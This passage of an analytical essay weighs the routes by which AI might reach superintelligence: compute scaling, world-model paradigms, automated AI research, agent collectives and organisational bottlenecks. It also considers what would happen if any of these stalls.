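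Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute far more to compute. They analyzed the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Their regression divides each model's score, expressed as log-odds, into the effects of training compute, release date and developer, plus a model-specific remainder. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. They conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

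That conclusion depends heavily on which models they compare. Their frontier starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B and ends 19 months later with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used about 5,000 times as much compute. OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 four months before Llama 2, so much of the 5,000-fold increase reflects a low starting point. At the usual fourfold growth a year, compute would have risen about 9-fold in 19 months. By their formula, that would add about 0.75 to the log-odds, close to the 0.7 from algorithmic progress shared across the industry. The two contributions are also nearly equal in the table above.

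The compute figures for many closed models are also outside estimates, although compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues left those models out. A more serious limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, so their results provide little evidence about the reinforcement learning that drove later progress. When they included the ten reasoning models in their data, the frontier appeared somewhat less dependent on scale.

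### The case for compute

The classic argument that compute matters most is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held the programs back. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, and so did speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that can't.

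"The Bitter Lesson" makes a claim about which algorithms win, though people often cite it as a reason to build bigger models. Sutton names search and learning, because both keep improving as compute grows. Someone still has to find good versions of them. The LSTM and the Transformer both learn from data, and a researcher in 2017 could not have known from the essay alone which one to scale.

Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess. Chess programs succeeded by searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out. In some problems, the number of possibilities grows so quickly that even a millionfold increase in compute barely helps without a good shortcut.

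Sutton himself is now hard to count among the defenders of scaling. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Sutton and David Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, for the concern that language models can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment.

A more current argument for compute concerns what happens after AI reaches human level. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's. They find it hard to see how such a collection would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single system were smarter than a person. For them, the main question may be whether chips, energy and money can keep growing long enough. Their argument is that scaling is enough once AI reaches human level, so it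 leaves open how AI gets that far.

### The case for a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models won't lead to superintelligence. He left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun argues that a young child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). AMI Labs is building such systems, called "world models".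 Its design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as individual pixels.

His paper with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik makes the argument in more detail. A deployed model learns "essentially *nothing*", so if its surroundings change, human experts have to collect new data and train it again. A larger training set can't fully solve this, because the real world keeps changing and always contains cases that were not in the data.

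Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation, as language models do. System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. System M controls what the system attends to and when it switches between the other two. Observation and action have complementary weaknesses. A system that only watches struggles to tell causes from correlations, while one that learns by acting needs a huge number of attempts. That many attempts is manageable in chess, but harder for a robot, which may have 200 to 300 independent ways to move. By watching first, the robot could learn a simpler description of the world and of its own movements, which would leave far fewer actions to try. The proposal is a roadmap, and Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an effective method for building such a system at scale.

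Engineers currently do the work of System M when they choose the data and the order of the training stages. If AI agents took over that engineering, a company's models could adapt to new conditions without human experts, even though each model's parameters stayed fixed after training. Adapting this way would take days or months, whereas a child adapts in seconds. That could be fast enough for improving algorithms but too slow for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

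An AI system can still learn in some ways while its parameters are fixed. Genewein and colleagues compare the notes, programs and proofs that AI systems produce to human culture. People became far more capable over the past few thousand years with almost the same genes, largely because each generation could use what earlier ones had written down. Similarly, an AI system can look up another system's results, and developers can train the next model on them.

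Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that current methods are not enough for human-level AI. Unlike LeCun, they think developers may be able to add what is missing without replacing the core. They also list flaws that might be fundamental. Models may hallucinate partly because their training text doesn't mark which statements are uncertain. Records of experts' decisions show what the experts did but not everything they knew, so a model that learns to act from them may later treat its own guess as if an informed expert had made it. These problems have eased with each generation of models. If one of them stopped easing while benchmark scores kept rising, the case for a new paradigm would be much stronger.

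Events in 2026 have made some versions of LeCun's position out of date. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index continued to rise, although Dupoux and colleagues wrote in March that even Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two prominent architects of scaling, had suggested that it might be reaching diminishing returns. Results in mathematics count against the concern that models can't go beyond human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time, and another of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups.

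LeCun now says that current AI replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (remarks in Seoul, reported in 박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The exception is large because mathematics and software are most of what a researcher needs to improve learning algorithms. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand the physical world well, they might still help find a method for building systems that do.

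### The case for the software loop

The claim that the software loop will dominate is about the future, so it can be true even though compute has contributed most so far. Forethought argues that the first systems to fully automate AI development could create dramatically more advanced AI within months, "even with fixed computing power". Software would have to become about 1,400 times as efficient to produce three years' worth of progress in one year on its own. If physical compute still grew 3.75-fold that year, software would account for about 85% of the year's growth, up from 45%.

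People who expect this usually expect broad superintelligence to follow soon. Mowshowitz writes that a system able to take over AI research would quickly lead to one that could do all white-collar work, because researchers could use the first to build the second. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. But Mowshowitz warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027.

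The best counterargument is that experiments may need more and more compute, so a fixed stock of chips would limit the loop. Estimates of the returns to research effort are too uncertain to settle this. METR's work at Anthropic strengthens one part of the case, because AI appears to have sped up research well before full automation. It doesn't test the claim about fixed compute, since Anthropic's compute kept growing.

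Progress can also accelerate even if the software loop isn't sufficient alone. A software loop and a chip loop that would each fade without the other can sustain each other.

### Superintelligence from many agents

AI could also become superintelligent without any individual model surpassing people. Research institutes solve problems that no single scientist could, and Genewein and colleagues think groups of human-level AI agents might do the same. Developers could organise such a group deliberately, for instance as a fully automated company, or it could emerge from a market in which agents buy and sell services.

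AI agents have some advantages over human staff. A company's chief executive can't talk to every employee, so large organisations need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. An AI executive could communicate with every agent directly. Developers can also copy a trained specialist as many times as they need. If specialisation saves compute, the group can use the savings to run more agents, which allows further specialisation.

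Labour would not be the main obstacle. With 30,000 experts, Genewein and colleagues' benchmark for superintelligence would require an AI to outdo 300,000 person-years of work in about one year. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which would provide about 67 times that much labour in a year, or nearly seven times as much if the estimate were ten times too high.

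However, extra agents help only with work that can be done in parallel. If 20% of a ten-year project has to be done one step at a time, the project takes at least two years at human speed, no matter how many agents join. Agents that think five times as fast could cut those two years to about five months, unless the steps are physical experiments.

Copies of one model may be too similar to benefit much from working together. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, since developers mostly give the same general model different instructions. The groups gain mainly from working in parallel. This description fits Maier's experiment, in which 936 agents checked one another's work well but had few new ideas.

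A useful test would keep the model and total compute fixed and vary only the number of agents and how they divide the work. If larger groups solved problems that smaller ones could not solve with the same compute, collectives would be a separate route to superintelligence. If results stopped improving at a few dozen agents, developers would do better to spend the compute on a stronger model.

### Human and organisational change

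Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, ask instead what sets the pace of AI's effects on society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think social transformation will be "bottlenecked by the speed of human and organizational change" more than by capability. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think such delays could be shortened, and want researchers to work out how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

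This is compatible with a fast software loop. An AI company could improve its models enormously while hospitals, courts and schools changed slowly. Kapoor and his co-authors also take AI-driven AI research seriously, though they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their position has changed with the evidence. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and its subtitle offered an alternative to seeing AI as a potential superintelligence. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and his co-authors plan regular tests for early signs of recursive self-improvement.

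Slow adoption can still hold back capabilities indirectly, because AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for chips. If revenue growth fell sharply while models kept improving, that would suggest adoption had become the limit. So far, the leading companies' revenue has grown very quickly.

Competition is the main reason to doubt that organisations will stay slow. Genewein and colleagues describe how rivalry between states favours those that adopt powerful technologies, whatever the effect on human welfare. Companies face similar pressure. A new firm staffed mostly by AI agents would not have to reorganise an existing workforce, and established firms might have to copy it or lose customers. The new firm would still need permits, court rulings and clinical trials, so Kapoor and colleagues' case is strongest in regulated industries and physical work.

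### If growth in compute stalls

If investment stopped growing and only hardware kept improving, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold to keep effective compute growing 11.25-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.8 times as fast. If the stock of chips also stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 2.2 times as fast. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's software progress is already 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That would be enough in either case, but Anthropic achieved it while its compute was growing, and some of the gain may have come from the extra experiments this allowed.

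Companies could also move compute from other uses into their largest training runs. OpenAI's final runs took about 10% of its research and development compute spending. Raising that share to 50% would make the runs five times as large, which would replace about 21 months of growth in investment. It would also cut the rest of that budget, including experiments, by more than 40%, so algorithmic progress would probably slow.

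Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow significantly if compute stops growing at its historical rate. Their prediction would look wrong if a leading company's compute stayed nearly flat for two years and its models still kept pace with those of rivals with more compute. The company would have to be at the frontier, because companies further behind can copy methods that others discovered.

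### If learning methods stall

Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that without the Transformer, algorithms would have improved only 1.2-fold a year. If progress slowed to that rate, physical compute would have to grow 9.4-fold a year to keep effective compute growing as fast as before. Hardware improvements would supply a factor of 1.5, so investment would have to rise more than sixfold every year. Starting from almost $1 trillion, it would reach about 5% of today's world output after one year and nearly a third after two. Compute could therefore make up for the slowdown in algorithms for perhaps a year, and shortages of memory and advanced chips might end that sooner.

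Cheaper ways to use existing models would help for longer. Developers could connect more agents, give them better tools and let them reason for longer on important problems. The resulting systems would be expensive to run, but they could do more even if the underlying models hardly improved.

Experiments that train models with old and new methods at several compute budgets would show a stall in methods most clearly. If years of work by people and AI agents produced only methods that gave the same small gain at every budget, and none that made performance improve faster with compute, the present paradigm would probably be close to its limit.

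### If automated research stalls

AI's help with research could also stop growing, perhaps because agents never learned to judge open-ended work. Companies would keep the help they already had, but a constant amount of help doesn't keep progress fast, because faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner.

We can use Jones's equation to estimate roughly how quickly the benefit would fade. Suppose AI has made software progress 2.5 times as fast, r is 1, and other research inputs keep growing as before. With λ between 0.6 and 1, half of the extra speed would disappear within about four to six months. The efficiency already gained would remain, and the speed-up would add a total of about 10 to 17 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress. After that, AI would improve at roughly its old rate, with algorithmic efficiency still tripling every year.

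If agents' share of research at Anthropic kept rising over the next year while the rate at which its models improve fell back towards its earlier trend, that would be a sign that automation was adding activity without adding much progress.

### Stalls that affect several routes

One route can make up for another only if the same problem doesn't stop both. Training runs, experiments, automated researchers and large groups of agents all use the same advanced chips, so a long interruption in supply would slow all of them at once. Better algorithms would then have to make up for the whole slowdown, with fewer experiments to help find them.

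Political decisions could have the same effect. Genewein and colleagues think a large, visible accident could make further scaling legally or commercially impossible even if it remained technically feasible. A limit on the size of training runs would leave developers free to work on algorithms and groups of agents, and might push them toward that work. A limit on automated research would still allow scaling and research by people. To slow every route, governments would have to restrict both, and each would worry that its rivals might not do the same.
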